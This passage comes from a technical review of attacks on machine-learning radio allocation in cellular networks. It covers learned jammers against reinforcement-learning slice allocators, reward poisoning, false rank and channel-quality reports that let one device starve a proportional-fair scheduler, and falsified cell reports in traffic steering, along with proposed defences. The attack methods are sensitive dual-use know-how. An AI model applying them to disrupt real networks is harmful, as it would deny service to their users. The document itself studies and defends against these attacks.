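A now ranks below B, and the allocator switches. It does not notice that the jammer has released A, because a block it doesn't use earns no reward and keeps its old estimate. Only a new attempt on A can correct the error, and the first one barely does:

$$59.7 + 0.1\,(3 + 0.95 \times 60 - 59.7) = 59.73$$

Three more successful attempts lift the allocator's estimate for A just above 59.8. The jammed slot lost 3 points, and each slot that uses B instead of A loses another 0.2. If the allocator tries A in one slot out of 100, the four attempts take about 400 slots, and using B in the meantime loses about 80 points. If it tries A in one slot out of four, they take about 16 slots, and using B loses less than the 3 points lost in the jammed slot.

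### A jammer that learns from failed requests

Shi and colleagues simulated one base station with 11 blocks and 30 devices, each requesting service once every 20 slots on average. The slot length, the request weights and the allocator's learning method are the same as in the flooding study. If the jammer hits a block assigned to a request, the request fails and earns no reward.

The attacker listens to find out which blocks are free and to detect negative acknowledgments (NACKs), the short messages that a device sends when a transmission to it has failed. It can recognize a NACK by its length and timing, without decoding it. Because the attacker cannot see the requests or their weights, it cannot copy the allocator. Instead, it trains an approximate surrogate, a second Q-learning policy whose state is the set of free blocks, whose action is the set of blocks to jam, and whose reward is the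 number of requests that fail as a result.

The attacker's energy budget limits how many blocks it can jam at once, and this limit ranges from one to five. When all 11 blocks are free and the limit is five, the attacker can jam any of 462 sets of five blocks or not jam at all. Each attack lasted 10,000 slots, or 2.3 seconds.

Shi and colleagues compared this jammer with two others on the same budget. A random jammer picks from all the blocks, and a myopic one maximises the immediate damage. Without an attack, the allocator earned 3.032 points per slot. The table gives the largest shortfall after the jamming stopped and the time until the average reward returned to normal. The shortfall mostly reflects the reward at the end of the attack.

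| Blocks jammed | Shortfall, random | Shortfall, myopic | Shortfall, learned | Slots to recover, random | Slots to recover, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.45 | 1,197 | 1,038 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.59 | 1.80 | 1,233 | 1,191 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.68 | 1.96 | 1,170 | 1,548 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1,180 | 2,086 |
| 5 | 2.27 | 1.77 | 2.71 | 1,202 | 2,038 |

With five blocks, the learned jammer reduced the allocator's reward by about 90%, and the random jammer reduced it by 75%. The paper's headline result is that the learned jammer caused a shortfall up to 53% larger and a total loss up to 59% larger than the myopic jammer did. Compared with random jamming at the same budget, its shortfall was 19% larger and its total loss 24% larger. With four blocks, the random jammer caused a slightly larger shortfall than the learned one and almost as large a total loss.

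Part of the learned jammer's advantage may come from listening for free blocks and picking only from those, while the random jammer also hits blocks already in use. A jammer that picked randomly among the free blocks would have been a fairer comparison. The random jammer's results are averages over 20 runs, and the paper mentions no such averaging for the learned jammer.

A later study, *Robust Network Slicing* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2023), makes a better case that learning helps the attacker. It simulates five base stations, 30 moving users and 16 channels. The jammer listens in one slot and jams up to eight channels in the next, with as much power per channel as a base station. It gets no feedback on whether its attacks succeed, not even NACKs. Without jamming, the allocators completed 93% of requests. A simple jammer that attacked the channels that were loudest in the previous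 slot reduced this to 82%, and one that learned to predict the busy channels reduced it to 74%. Even with a million times more power, the simple jammer only reduced it to 75%.

### What remains when the jamming stops

In the simulation by Shi and colleagues, the reward took 2,038 slots (about 0.47 seconds) to return to normal after the learned five-block attack. Most of this delay comes from the way they measured recovery, although they attribute it to the time the allocator needs to correct its estimates.

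The reported reward is an average over the previous 1,000 slots. When the jammer stops, all of those slots have been attacked, so even an allocator that recovered instantly would need about 1,000 more to replace them in the average. During that time, the shortfall would shrink evenly from its largest value $G$ to zero and add up to about $500\,G$. For the learned attack, $G$ is 2.714, so the averaging alone accounts for 1,357 of the reported 1,410 points. For random jamming, the same calculation gives 1,137 of the reported 1,141 points.

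The 53 points left over for the learned attack are a rough estimate of the reward lost to bad learning after the jamming stopped. In normal operation, the allocator earns that much in about 18 slots. It lost roughly 27,000 points during the attack, if the shortfall was about the same throughout. The 53-point estimate assumes that the reward was steady at the end of the attack, and chance could account for all of it or hide a somewhat larger loss. Even so, the loss from bad learning after the attack looks tiny compared with the loss during it.

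Bad learning may also have caused some of the loss during the attack, but Shi and colleagues did not expose a fixed allocation rule to the same jammer, which would be needed to find out. Their results do show that learning helped the defender against myopic jamming. The allocator's reward kept rising during the attack because the jammer was predictable and the allocator learned to avoid it, which a fixed rule could not have done. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit for a single radio link, where a transmitter learned to keep its data rate high by changing its power, modulation and channel as the jammer changed tactics.

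Slow recovery from jamming doesn't prove that a model has learned something false. In *Jamming-Resilient PRB Reservation for Latency-Critical O-RAN Network Slicing*, Delavari and Farooq (2026) simulated a cell in which jamming removes capacity and data piles up in queues. When the jammer stops, the queues still have to drain, so delays stay high for a while under any allocator. Devices at the edge of the cell make this worse because they need more resource blocks for the same amount of data.

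### Recovery of service guarantees

Slice customers care more about their service-level agreement (SLA) than about the allocator's reward. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) builds on the earlier attack to measure SLA violations. The base station in the paper has 11 blocks and three slices. A request needs five blocks in the slice for high data rates, three in the slice for low delay and one in the slice for large numbers of sensors. Both the allocator and the jammer use deep reinforcement learning, and the jammer can hit five blocks at a time.

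The jammer earns a point for each failed transmission. Attacking the high-rate slice would use its whole budget for one failure, while four blocks are enough to disrupt both other slices. It therefore learned to mostly avoid the high-rate slice. The other two slices had severe violations at nearly identical rates and took longer to recover. The allocator's reward eventually returned to the level of an allocator that had never been attacked. Tashman and Cherkaoui show these results in charts but do not give exact rates or recovery times in the text.

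Some of the delay in recovery comes from how the SLA is defined. The low-delay slice must have at least 95% of its requests served over a window of the last 20 slots. It makes about eight requests in that window, so a single failure puts it in violation until the failure drops out of the window. This would happen under any allocator, including a fixed rule.

The allocation problem is also unusually easy. The three slices together need nine of the 11 blocks, so they never compete for capacity, and the best policy is always to serve every request. A fixed rule would do this before, during and after the attack. The learned allocator could do worse by learning to refuse a jammed slice, since serving and refusing it earn the same reward while the jamming lasts. The study doesn't compare the allocator with a fixed rule or the jammer with a random one, so it doesn't show how much of the harm comes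 from learning or how much the jammer's intelligence adds.

### Errors passed from one model to another

An operator with many base stations can use transfer learning to avoid training each allocator from scratch. An experienced model (the expert) passes its value estimates to a new one (the learner). *Smart Jamming Attack and Mitigation on Deep Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Salehi, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) simulates a jammer that attacks such a system. The learner adds the expert's estimates to its own, so it can inherit errors caused by jamming.

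The simulated network has 20 MHz of spectrum, divided into 13 groups of blocks, and between 10 and 40 devices. The text describes three base stations, but the parameter table lists five. The jammer detects which blocks are in use by measuring their energy, then learns where to transmit while limiting its own energy use. It reduced the throughput of the high-rate slice by 50% and increased the latency of the low-delay slice by 60%, for both the expert and the learner. Constant jamming did less damage, and random jamming did the least. However, Salehi and colleagues do not state that the three jammers used equal energy, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to learning.

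These losses occurred while the jammer was transmitting, so they combine spoiled transmissions with bad allocations. Measuring the harm a learner inherits from its expert would require jamming the expert's cell but not the learner's. Indirect evidence suggests that spoiled transmissions cause most of the loss here too. Salehi and colleagues suspended the allocator's learning whenever they detected an attack, but this did little against the learned jammer, which kept jamming the blocks in use. If corrupted learning had caused most of the damage, suspending it should have helped much more.

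### A jammer designed to poison

The jammers in these studies mostly earn their reward by disrupting transmissions as they happen, so they learn to maximise radio loss. An attacker trying to teach the allocator a bad policy would instead jam only when the allocator made a good choice and stay silent when it made a bad one. As the allocator learned to avoid the good choices, the attacker would need to transmit less.

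*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows when such an attack is possible in problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy in almost all of $T$ episodes, at a total attack cost that grows more slowly than $T$. This is possible if and only if there is a false reward function that agrees with the true one wherever the learner follows the target policy and makes each target action better than every alternative by some margin $\epsilon > 0$. Otherwise, the cost grows in proportion to $T$, even against a learning algorithm with no special defences.

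It is not known whether slice allocation is vulnerable in this sense. The theory assumes an attacker who sees every state and action and can raise or lower the reward, whereas a jammer can only lower it, by spoiling a transmission. Because the question is open, the small learning loss in the 2021 simulation does not set an upper limit on the damage that an attack designed to poison the learning could do.

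### Halted updates, random choices and false feedback

Shi and colleagues tested several defences. One freezes the allocator's estimates when its average reward falls by 10%. This keeps the jammer from corrupting them further but does not protect the transmissions being jammed. It also stops the adaptation that worked so well against the myopic jammer. A jammer that kept the drop below 10% would presumably not trigger the freeze, and an ordinary fall in demand might trigger it.

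Other defences try to make the attacker's surrogate less accurate. The allocator can choose at random among equally good actions, or among all actions worth at least half as much as the best. The second option is less predictable but can reduce performance even when nobody is attacking. Devices can also send their NACKs on blocks that the jammer is not jamming, so that it underestimates its success. None of these measures helps against a jammer that picks blocks at random, since it doesn't use a surrogate.

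With 11 blocks, all the defences shortened recovery when the attacker jammed three or more. When it jammed two, recovery was slower with the random choices than with no defence. Shi and colleagues give exact figures for a smaller cell with five blocks, where they combined the freeze, the wider random choice and the misplaced NACKs. With two blocks jammed, the combination reduced the total loss from 418 points to 321, close to the 308 that random jamming caused without any defence. It therefore removed most of the advantage the attacker had gained by learning. With one block jammed, the combination slightly increased the total loss, from 253 to 267.

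### Decoys, ensembles and reserved blocks

Salehi and colleagues propose using an extra antenna to transmit decoy signals on unused blocks, so that the jammer mistakes them for blocks in use and attacks them instead. They report 80% better throughput and 70% lower latency than under attack. These figures make more sense as shares of the damage repaired, which would put throughput at 90% of normal and latency at 18% above normal. A literal 70% cut would bring latency down to about half its normal level, which a decoy could hardly achieve.

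Decoys need extra power and hardware, and the defender has to observe the jammer's actions. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would fail against a jammer that could predict the real allocation. A fully loaded cell would also have no unused blocks for decoys.

Wang and colleagues instead gave the allocator an *ensemble* of five policies and had it draw one at random in each slot. The probabilities come from game theory. The allocator records how well each policy has done in different conditions and calculates the mix that leaves an opponent the least to exploit. To keep the policies from becoming copies of each other, policy $e$ trains on the reward

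$$R_e = u - \zeta \sum_{e' \ne e} \sigma_{e'}\,\rho(e,e')$$

where $u$ is the ordinary reward, $\sigma_{e'}$ the probability of choosing policy $e'$, $\rho(e,e')$ the number of channels that both policies would pick, and $\zeta$ the weight of the penalty for overlap.

Against the learned jammer at equal power, a single policy completed 74% of requests and the ensemble 85%, compared with about 95% for either without jamming. The ensemble recovered about half of the loss without measurably hurting performance in normal operation, but it requires training and storing five policies instead of one. When the jammer also used an ensemble, the defender's completion rate fell to 79%. Wang and colleagues tested fixed allocation rules only without jamming, where the learned allocator beat them, so it is unknown whether it keeps that lead under attack.

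The remaining defence addresses the radio loss directly. Delavari and Farooq hold 18 blocks in reserve, about 8% of the cell's downlink capacity, and train a controller to release them when queues grow or jamming begins. Under the same attack, the controller kept delays low with fewer reserve blocks than a rule that replaced jammed blocks roughly one for one, because that rule used up its reserve when jamming was heavier. However, the jammer followed a set on-off pattern and did not try to mislead the controller.

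### From eleven blocks to a full cell

All of these results come from simulations, and most of the simulated cells are very small. Jamming five of 11 blocks covers 45% of the spectrum. The cell simulated by Delavari and Farooq has 273 blocks in 100 MHz, so jamming the same share would require hitting about 124 at once. A limit on the number of jammed blocks doesn't account for this difficulty, because a jammer with fixed power has less power for each block as it jams more of them. Delavari and Farooq assume a jammer that removes at most 20 blocks, or 9% of the downlink.

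A larger cell would also need a different allocator. Shi and colleagues note that their table of estimates grows with the square of the number of blocks, and they recommend a neural network for larger cells. A jammed transmission changes only one entry in a table, but in a neural network it also shifts the estimates for similar situations. A wrong estimate for one block could therefore spread to neighbouring blocks, or a few unjammed transmissions could correct many estimates at once. An experiment with 11 blocks and a table cannot show which effect is stronger.

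Small user populations also limit the results. With 30 devices, or only three slices, an attacker can learn a fairly stable pattern of demand. In a busy cell, devices constantly arrive, leave and move. This would make allocations harder to predict, but it would also make the allocator's rewards noisier, so a small amount of deliberate jamming might go unnoticed.

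## False channel reports that capture a scheduler

A base station relies on each device to describe its own radio channel, so an ordinary device can sometimes disrupt a cell without jamming it by sending one false number.

Many networks send and receive on different frequencies (frequency-division duplex), so the base station can't measure the channel it transmits on. It has to rely on the devices' measurements, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Impact of Channel State Misreporting on Multi-user Massive MIMO Scheduling Performance*. Networks that use one frequency for both directions in turn (time-division duplex) depend less on device reports. According to Wiesmayr, Maggi and colleagues (2025) in *SALAD*, the base station in these networks can estimate the strength of its own signal from what the device transmits, but it can't observe interference at the device.

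A device's report includes a channel quality indicator (CQI), which is a whole number from 0 to 15, and a rank indicator. The *rank* is the number of parallel data streams, or layers, that the channel can carry between the antennas at either end. Encryption can protect a report on its way to the base station, but it does not stop a device from sending a false one.

### One lie that takes every channel

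Hong and Garcia (2012) give a small example in *Mechanism Design for Base Station Association and Resource Allocation*. One base station has three channels, transmits one unit of power on each, and assigns each channel to the device that reports the higher gain. The noise level is 1 everywhere.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device 1, true gain | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Device 2, true gain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
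| Device 2, false report | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A channel with gain $g$ carries $\ln(1+g)$ nats per second (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With honest reports, device 1 gets channels 1 and 2 and a rate of 2.20, while device 2 gets channel 3 and a rate of 1.10. When device 2 sends false reports, it gets all three channels and device 1 gets nothing. Device 2's rate rises by over 70% to 1.91, while total throughput falls from 3.29 to 1.91.

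The Jain index also falls. With honest reports, the rates are in the ratio 2 to 1, so $J = (2+1)^2 / [2\,(2^2+1^2)] = 0.9$. After the false report, one device gets all the throughput and $J = 0.5$, the lowest possible value for two devices.

The false report benefits device 2 because Hong and Garcia assume a coding method that lets the device receive at whatever rate its real channel supports. A conventional base station would choose a rate to suit the claimed gain of 3, and transmissions on the first two channels would mostly fail. Device 1 would still starve, but device 2 would not benefit.

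Which lie benefits a device also depends on what the devices share. A device wins blocks by exaggerating its channel if each block goes to one device. When several devices share a block and divide the base station's power, a device can gain power by understating its channel, because the base station often compensates weak channels. *An Energy-Efficient Power Allocation Game with Selfish Channel State Reporting* (2012) models devices that want as much power as possible and can report any channel gain. Zhang and colleagues calculated the harm for 32 devices that share a block and receive equal signal quality. If one device understates its channel a hundredfold, the others lose about 68% of their data rate when signals are weak. That figure comes from an approximation, and the formula behind it gives about 76%.

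*False-CSI Attacks in Power-Domain NOMA for 6G* (Jafarli, Ebrahim and Uludag, 2026) describes the same incentive in non-orthogonal multiple access (NOMA), a technique proposed for 6G in which devices share a block at different power levels. In the paper's taxonomy, the stealthiest false report is only mildly inaccurate. The base station still ranks the two devices correctly, so nothing looks abnormal, but the device that sent the false report gets more of the power.

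### The memory in proportional fairness

A base station that always served the best channel would leave devices with poor reception waiting indefinitely. Many therefore use *proportional fair* scheduling, which ranks each device $i$ in slot $t$ by its possible rate divided by its average delivered rate:

$$s_i(t) = \frac{r_i(t)}{\bar R_i(t) + \varepsilon}, \qquad \bar R_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,\bar R_i(t) + \alpha\, d_i(t)$$

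Here $r_i$ is the rate the channel could support, $\bar R_i$ is the average, and $d_i$ is the number of bits delivered in the slot. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the update factor $\alpha$ sets how quickly older slots lose weight in the average.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the average of a device that receives nothing shrinks by 5% per slot. About half is left after 14 slots (7 ms at 0.5 ms per slot), 36% after 20 and 0.6% after 100. The score of a waiting device therefore roughly doubles every 7 ms, so it soon gets a turn.

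The weakness is that $d_i$ is zero both for a device that is waiting and for a device whose transmissions fail, so a device that uses its blocks but receives nothing keeps the same priority as a device that the base station has not scheduled.

Suppose, for example, that the attacker's average has fallen to zero and $\varepsilon$ is 1 bit. An honest device has a channel 10% better than the attacker's and has just received 40,000 bits, which puts its average at about 2,000. It outranks the attacker again only when $\bar R + 1 < 1.1$, so it has to wait about 193 slots, or 97 ms, for its average to fall from 2,000 to 0.1. A device with a worse channel than the attacker's never outranks the attacker unless the attacker receives some data.

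The wait depends heavily on $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$. If $\varepsilon$ were 1,000 bits, the same device would wait about 59 slots, though a large $\varepsilon$ also weakens the protection for devices with poor channels. If $\alpha$ were 0.01, which gives the scheduler a longer memory, the wait would grow to more than 800 slots.

### A device that claims one layer too many

Barker, Boone and colleagues tested this weakness in simulation in *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation* (2026). Their simulated cell had four devices and 273 resource blocks, and in each downlink slot the scheduler gave all the blocks to one device. They ran 3,300 paired simulations of 200 slots, or 100 ms, each. The honest and attacked runs in each pair used the same channels, traffic and random numbers, and differed only in the falsified field.

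In the main experiment, every device's channel supports two layers, but one device reports three or more. The base station acts on the report and sends more layers than the device can decode. The device's average throughput stays near zero, so proportional fairness gives it the next slot as well. The table compares proportional fairness with round-robin, which serves the devices in fixed rotation. Each waiting time is the longest wait in a run, averaged over all runs.

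| Scheduler and report | Attacker's share of slots | Jain index, blocks | Jain index, delivered data | Longest wait of honest devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fair, honest | 24–26% | 0.997 | 0.999 | 4.7–5.3 ms |
| Proportional fair, inflated | 94–95% | 0.28 | 0.72–0.73 | 41–56 ms |
| Round-robin, honest | 25% | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.5 ms |
| Round-robin, inflated | 25% | 1.000 | 0.75 | 1.5 ms |

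The attacker receives no data in any of the attacked runs, so the attack denies service rather than stealing capacity. Its likely source is a saboteur or a faulty phone. The three honest devices' combined share of the slots falls from about 75% to about 5%. To destroy as many of their slots with noise, a jammer would have to cover the whole 100 MHz carrier nearly all the time, whereas the false report needs no extra power.

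Barker and colleagues count only downlink slots, which make up 28 of every 40, so their reported waits understate the elapsed time. When all slots are counted, waits of 41–56 ms become roughly 59–79 ms. Each run could record a wait of at most 70 ms by their count, and some waits came within half a millisecond of that limit, so longer simulations might show longer waits.

The Jain index of 0.28 follows directly from the shares. If the attacker has 94.6% of the blocks and the others 1.8% each, then

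$$J = \frac{1}{4\,(0.946^2 + 3 \times 0.018^2)} \approx 0.28$$

A fairness index computed from delivered data does not reveal the attack. Under round-robin, three devices receive equal amounts and the attacker receives nothing, so $J = 3/4$. Under proportional fairness, the three honest devices receive a small fraction of that data but still share it almost equally, so the index is nearly the same. An operator would have to compute the index from allocated blocks to distinguish a device that harms only itself from one that starves the others.

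Claiming one extra layer had as much effect as claiming more. In a second street layout, the antennas allowed only one layer, so the false claim was cut back to one and had no effect. Random values for the target's preferred antenna weighting did much less harm than a false rank, raising the target's share only to about 32%.

This scheduler applies the same fixed formula in every slot, and Barker and colleagues trained no model. To check that the formula alone explains the result, they recomputed every decision from the recorded averages and got the same winner each time. They calculate the numerator $r_i$ from the true channel, so false reports do harm only through failed deliveries. A scheduler that also based $r_i$ on the reports would give a lying user a second way to influence its decisions.

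The size of the effect may differ in a live network. Commercial schedulers can split the blocks in one slot among devices and may use different constants. The simulation also leaves out the timing of retransmissions and interference between devices. The standards do not prescribe a scheduler, so a manufacturer's base station may already override a reported rank when transmissions at that rank keep failing.

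### What the link-adaptation controllers learn

Barker and colleagues repeated the attack with three controllers for link adaptation, the function that chooses the transmission rate. The usual controller, outer-loop link adaptation (OLLA), adds a correction to the signal quality implied by the latest CQI. The correction falls by a fixed step after each failed transmission and rises by a smaller step after each success. If the fixed step is 1 dB and the target is 10% failures, each success raises the correction by 0.11 dB.

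Self-adaptive link adaptation (SALAD), the method of Wiesmayr and colleagues, ignores the CQI in its basic form. It keeps an estimate $\tilde\gamma$ of the signal quality and updates it from the acknowledgements and NACKs that the device returns:

$$\tilde\gamma \leftarrow \tilde\gamma + \frac{\eta}{w}\,(p - n)$$

Here $p$ is the failure probability predicted from the current estimate, $n$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $w$ describes how gradually failures set in as the signal weakens. With $\eta = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, an unexpected failure ($p = 0.1$) lowers SALAD's estimate by 1.8 dB, while an expected one ($p = 0.9$) lowers it by only 0.2 dB.

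SALAD learns only in a narrow sense. It adjusts one number per connection by online gradient descent, the same kind of correction that trains a neural network, but it has no neural network or training phase and takes failure rates from precomputed tables. Wiesmayr and colleagues show that, if feedback arrived without delay, SALAD would amount to OLLA with a variable step and a variable target. In their tests with a commercial phone and a 5G radio, SALAD achieved up to 15% more throughput than OLLA.

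None of the three rate controllers tested protected the cell from rank inflation. The attacker took 96% of the slots with OLLA, 92% with SALAD, and 96% with a SALAD variant that also uses the CQI. All three controllers choose a rate, and lowering the rate does not make a transmission succeed when it has more layers than the channel can carry.

When the attacker inflated the CQI instead, adaptation helped the defender. Barker and colleagues tested exaggerations of up to 30 dB in the one-layer layout. At 24 dB and above, the attacker's share was 92–96% with OLLA but 33–35% with the SALAD variant that also uses the CQI. With basic SALAD, the share stayed at 25% because the false CQI had no effect on the rate.

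A device that exaggerates by 24 dB claims a signal about 250 times stronger than the real one. The true signal quality averaged around 10 dB, and a real CQI can't exceed 15, so an actual device probably couldn't exaggerate that much. OLLA should also eventually cancel a constant exaggeration, since every failed transmission lowers its estimate, but the 100 ms runs are too short to show how soon.

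SALAD's immunity is limited because the device also generates the acknowledgements. Barker and colleagues randomly flipped up to half of the acknowledgements across all devices, and the devices' shares of blocks stayed nearly equal. They did not test the case where one device deliberately falsifies its acknowledgements.

### False reports to a reinforcement-learning scheduler

Only one experiment seems to have tested devices that misreport to an RL scheduler. *FGGM* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2025) attacks a simulated base station that aims a separate beam at each device, so it can serve up to four devices in the same block. Finding the best group becomes impractical as the number of devices grows, so a trained policy uses the devices' channels, possible rates and past average rates to choose the group. The policy's reward is the proportional-fair score of the chosen group.

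The attackers have a copy of the trained policy but do not know the other devices' channels. They get a plausible range for those channels from the mean and standard deviation of the training inputs, which are stored in the copy. The attack calculates an upper limit on the value the policy could give any group containing a victim across that range, and searches for false channel reports that lower this limit. The attackers compute these reports once and send the same ones throughout the run.

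In a cell of eight devices, four of them attackers, the data rate of the worst-served victim fell from 88.5 to 26.6 MB/s, a loss of 70%. A simpler search that tried sample values for the victims' channels reduced it to 52.3 MB/s. With eight attackers among 16 devices, the loss was 46%. A lone attacker reduced the victims' rate by 9.5% more than a device that sent random values did. The paper's list of contributions describes this result differently, as a 9.5% loss of throughput.

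An attacker can report the random values without knowing the policy, yet in the eight-device cell they reduced the policy's performance to that of a scheduler that picks devices at random. Le and colleagues attribute this to the lack of adversarial training, which means training on deliberately falsified inputs.

Le and colleagues did not show that a fixed rule would have done better. They compared against a proportional-fair scheduler that searches every possible group, but ran it only without an attack. That scheduler uses the same channel information, so it might have lost as much. They also mention MUSTER, an earlier attack in which a few devices subverted a conventional method of choosing the group that used no machine learning, so fixed rules are not safe either.

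Other learned schedulers take similar inputs. *From Simulation to Practice* (2024) describes one that uses the CQI, the rank, and the similarity between devices' preferred beams, and it states that all the scheduler's inputs come from standard channel and buffer reports.

The missing experiment would test a proportional-fair rule and a trained policy in the same cell against one device that sends false channel reports and has no inside knowledge. The outcome is hard to predict. A frozen policy that has learned to imitate proportional fairness may share its weakness in handling failed deliveries. A policy that keeps learning from delivered data would get no reward for serving the attacker and might stop doing so, but it could also stop serving an honest device whose reception is temporarily poor, for the same reason.

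### Checks on reports and records of slots

Barker and colleagues propose, but did not build, a check in which the base station compares each reported rank with its own evidence about the channel before acting on it. This check should be easiest in time-division networks, where the base station can measure the device's uplink signal over a channel that resembles the downlink. The evidence is weaker in frequency-division networks. Zhang and colleagues note that the signal's direction is similar on the uplink and downlink frequencies, so a false direction is easier to detect than a false strength, which is hard to tell from ordinary fading.

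A check must also tolerate honest errors. Wiesmayr and colleagues found the CQI reports in their over-the-air tests so unreliable that they switched them off, even though no one was falsifying them. Jafarli and colleagues warn that several attackers could each add a small bias, so that no single report looks odd.

The rank attack is much easier to detect because every transmission to the attacker fails. A base station could drop to fewer layers after a run of failures, regardless of what the device reports. It could also calculate the average $\bar R_i$ from the bits it sends instead of the bits that arrive. The attacker's score would then fall each time it won a slot, as an honest device's does. This would disadvantage devices at the edge of the cell, which lose more transmissions and currently get some compensation for them. The experiments don't include either change.

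Older fixes to proportional fairness do not stop a device that inflates its rank. They freeze a device's average while it is idle, so that it cannot wait for the average to fade and then demand a burst of data. A device that inflates its rank is never idle, so the freeze never applies.

To detect these attacks, Barker and colleagues recommend that the distributed unit, where the scheduler runs, keep a slot-by-slot record of who received which blocks. A one-second performance report can average out twenty 50 ms blackouts, and the near-real-time RIC is too slow to follow single slots.

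An operator that counts blocks per device should be able to see a sustained attack without slot-level records, because a device with 95% of the blocks and no delivered data stands out even over a full second. Slot-level records matter more against intermittent attacks. An attacker that inflated its rank for 100 ms in every second would average about 32% of the blocks, not far above its fair share of 25%.

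### The limits of round-robin

Round-robin stopped the capture completely in these simulations because it does not use the reports to choose which device to serve. It still wasted the quarter of the slots that went to the attacker. It also gives up the main benefit of proportional fairness, which is serving each device when its channel is good. Barker and colleagues do not propose it as a replacement.

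Round-robin scheduling gives weaker protection against false reports when several devices share a block. Zhang and colleagues studied a round-robin scheduler that groups devices by reported channel strength and serves each group in turn. Every device still gets a turn, but its share of the group's power depends on the reports, so a device that understates its channel strength takes power from the others.

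When devices are otherwise similar, the average harm rises and falls as the number of liars grows. Suppose each block serves ten devices. A device that greatly understates its channel lands in the weakest group and takes power from nine honest devices. Ten such devices fill that group and harm almost nobody else, but an eleventh lands in another group and harms the honest devices there. If the devices' real channels differ widely, attackers can avoid this effect by understating only slightly, so that they stay in their proper groups. The loss then grows almost in proportion to the number of attackers.

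### Allocation rules that make honesty pay

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no participant can do better by lying. Hong and Garcia achieve this with a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each device a tax equal to the throughput that the others lose because of its presence.

In the three-channel example, device 1 would have a rate of 2.89 if it were alone. An honest device 2 reduces that rate to 2.20, so device 2 pays a tax of 0.69 and keeps a net benefit of $1.10 - 0.69 = 0.41$. If device 2 lies and takes every channel, device 1 gets nothing and device 2's tax rises to 2.89. Its net benefit is then $1.91 - 2.89 = -0.98$, which is worse than if it had told the truth.

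With several base stations, finding the best assignment of devices to stations is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Hong and Garcia therefore apply the tax at each station separately and let each device choose its station. Once no device can gain by switching, total throughput is at least half the optimum.

In *A Mean Field Game Approach to Scheduling in Cellular Systems*, Manjrekar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2013) use an auction to learn how urgently each phone application needs service. The highest bidder gets the slot and pays the second-highest bid. In equilibrium, the auction serves the longest queue first, as a scheduler with full information about the queues would.

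Taxes and auctions deter false reports from people who want more data. The attacker in the rank-inflation study receives no data, so it is already acting against its own interest as a customer. A tax might make the sabotage expensive, but if the phone is hijacked, its owner would pay the tax instead of the attacker, as with charges for reserved slices.

A guaranteed share is more useful against sabotage than strategy-proofness is. You, Zhao and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two properties in *Hierarchical Multi-resource Fair Queueing for Packet Processing*. A strategy-proof scheduler, as they define it, prevents a data flow from finishing sooner by inflating its demands. A share guarantee gives each flow at least its prescribed part of a resource, however the other flows behave. Their schedulers have both properties, but they run in equipment such as firewalls, where processing times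 are easier to verify than radio channels.

A mobile scheduler could adopt the guarantee and assign the remaining slots by proportional fairness. In the four-device cell, reserving one downlink slot in ten for each device would limit the attacker to 70% of the slots and the other devices' waits to about ten slots, whatever any device reported. In a cell with a hundred active devices, each could be guaranteed at most one slot in a hundred, which would use up every slot and turn the scheduler into round-robin.

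## Misdirected traffic, power and cell switching

A scheduler can only divide the capacity its cell has. Three other functions determine how much capacity the cell has and how many devices share it. Researchers have attacked machine-learning versions of all three by falsifying their inputs.

| Function | Main inputs | Decision | Who could alter the inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic steering | Load and throughput of cells, signal quality of devices | Which cell serves a device | An untrusted cell, a malicious xApp | Neighbouring cells' customers, good service for the devices that move |
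| Cell switching | Share of resource blocks in use in each cell | Which cells to turn on or off | A malicious rApp, an intruder in the performance database | Capacity at busy times, or electricity at quiet ones |
| Power allocation | Positions of devices | Transmit power for each device | Anyone who can spoof positions or edit them in the database | Throughput |

### A cell that exaggerates its service

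One common design, available as open-source O-RAN software, steers traffic with four xApps. The first collects measurements from the cells and writes them to the controller's database. The second runs every 10 ms and looks for devices whose service has become abnormal. For each of these devices, the third predicts the quality of service every neighbouring cell would provide. The fourth compares the predictions and decides whether to move the device, following a policy from the non-real-time RIC.

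The third xApp uses *vector autoregression*, which predicts the next set of measurements as a weighted sum of the last $p$ sets:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = c + A_1 y_t + A_2 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p+1}$$

Here $y_t$ is the list of measurements at time $t$. The xApp fits the weights $c$ and $A_1,\dots,A_p$ to past data, much of which comes from the neighbouring cell itself.

*Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks in which a cell reports false data. The attacker is an operator that shares a network with others and earns money for each device it serves. In the United Kingdom, for example, four operators already share indoor small cells. An intruder who had compromised a cell through its supply chain could mount the same attack in a network with a single operator.

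The attacker needs to know which steering method the network uses but does not need a copy of the predictor. It trains a surrogate predictor and searches for small changes to its own reports that move the surrogate's forecast to a higher grade on a four-step scale from poor to excellent. It then sends the altered reports to the controller.

Aizikovich and colleagues connected a network simulator to the open-source near-real-time RIC and let 50 devices move at random among six cells. The table gives the average number of devices per cell. Each attack started from the same conditions as the attack-free run listed beside it.

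| Cell | Honest | Cell 5 lies | Honest | Cells 1 and 5 lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 14.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 7.2 |

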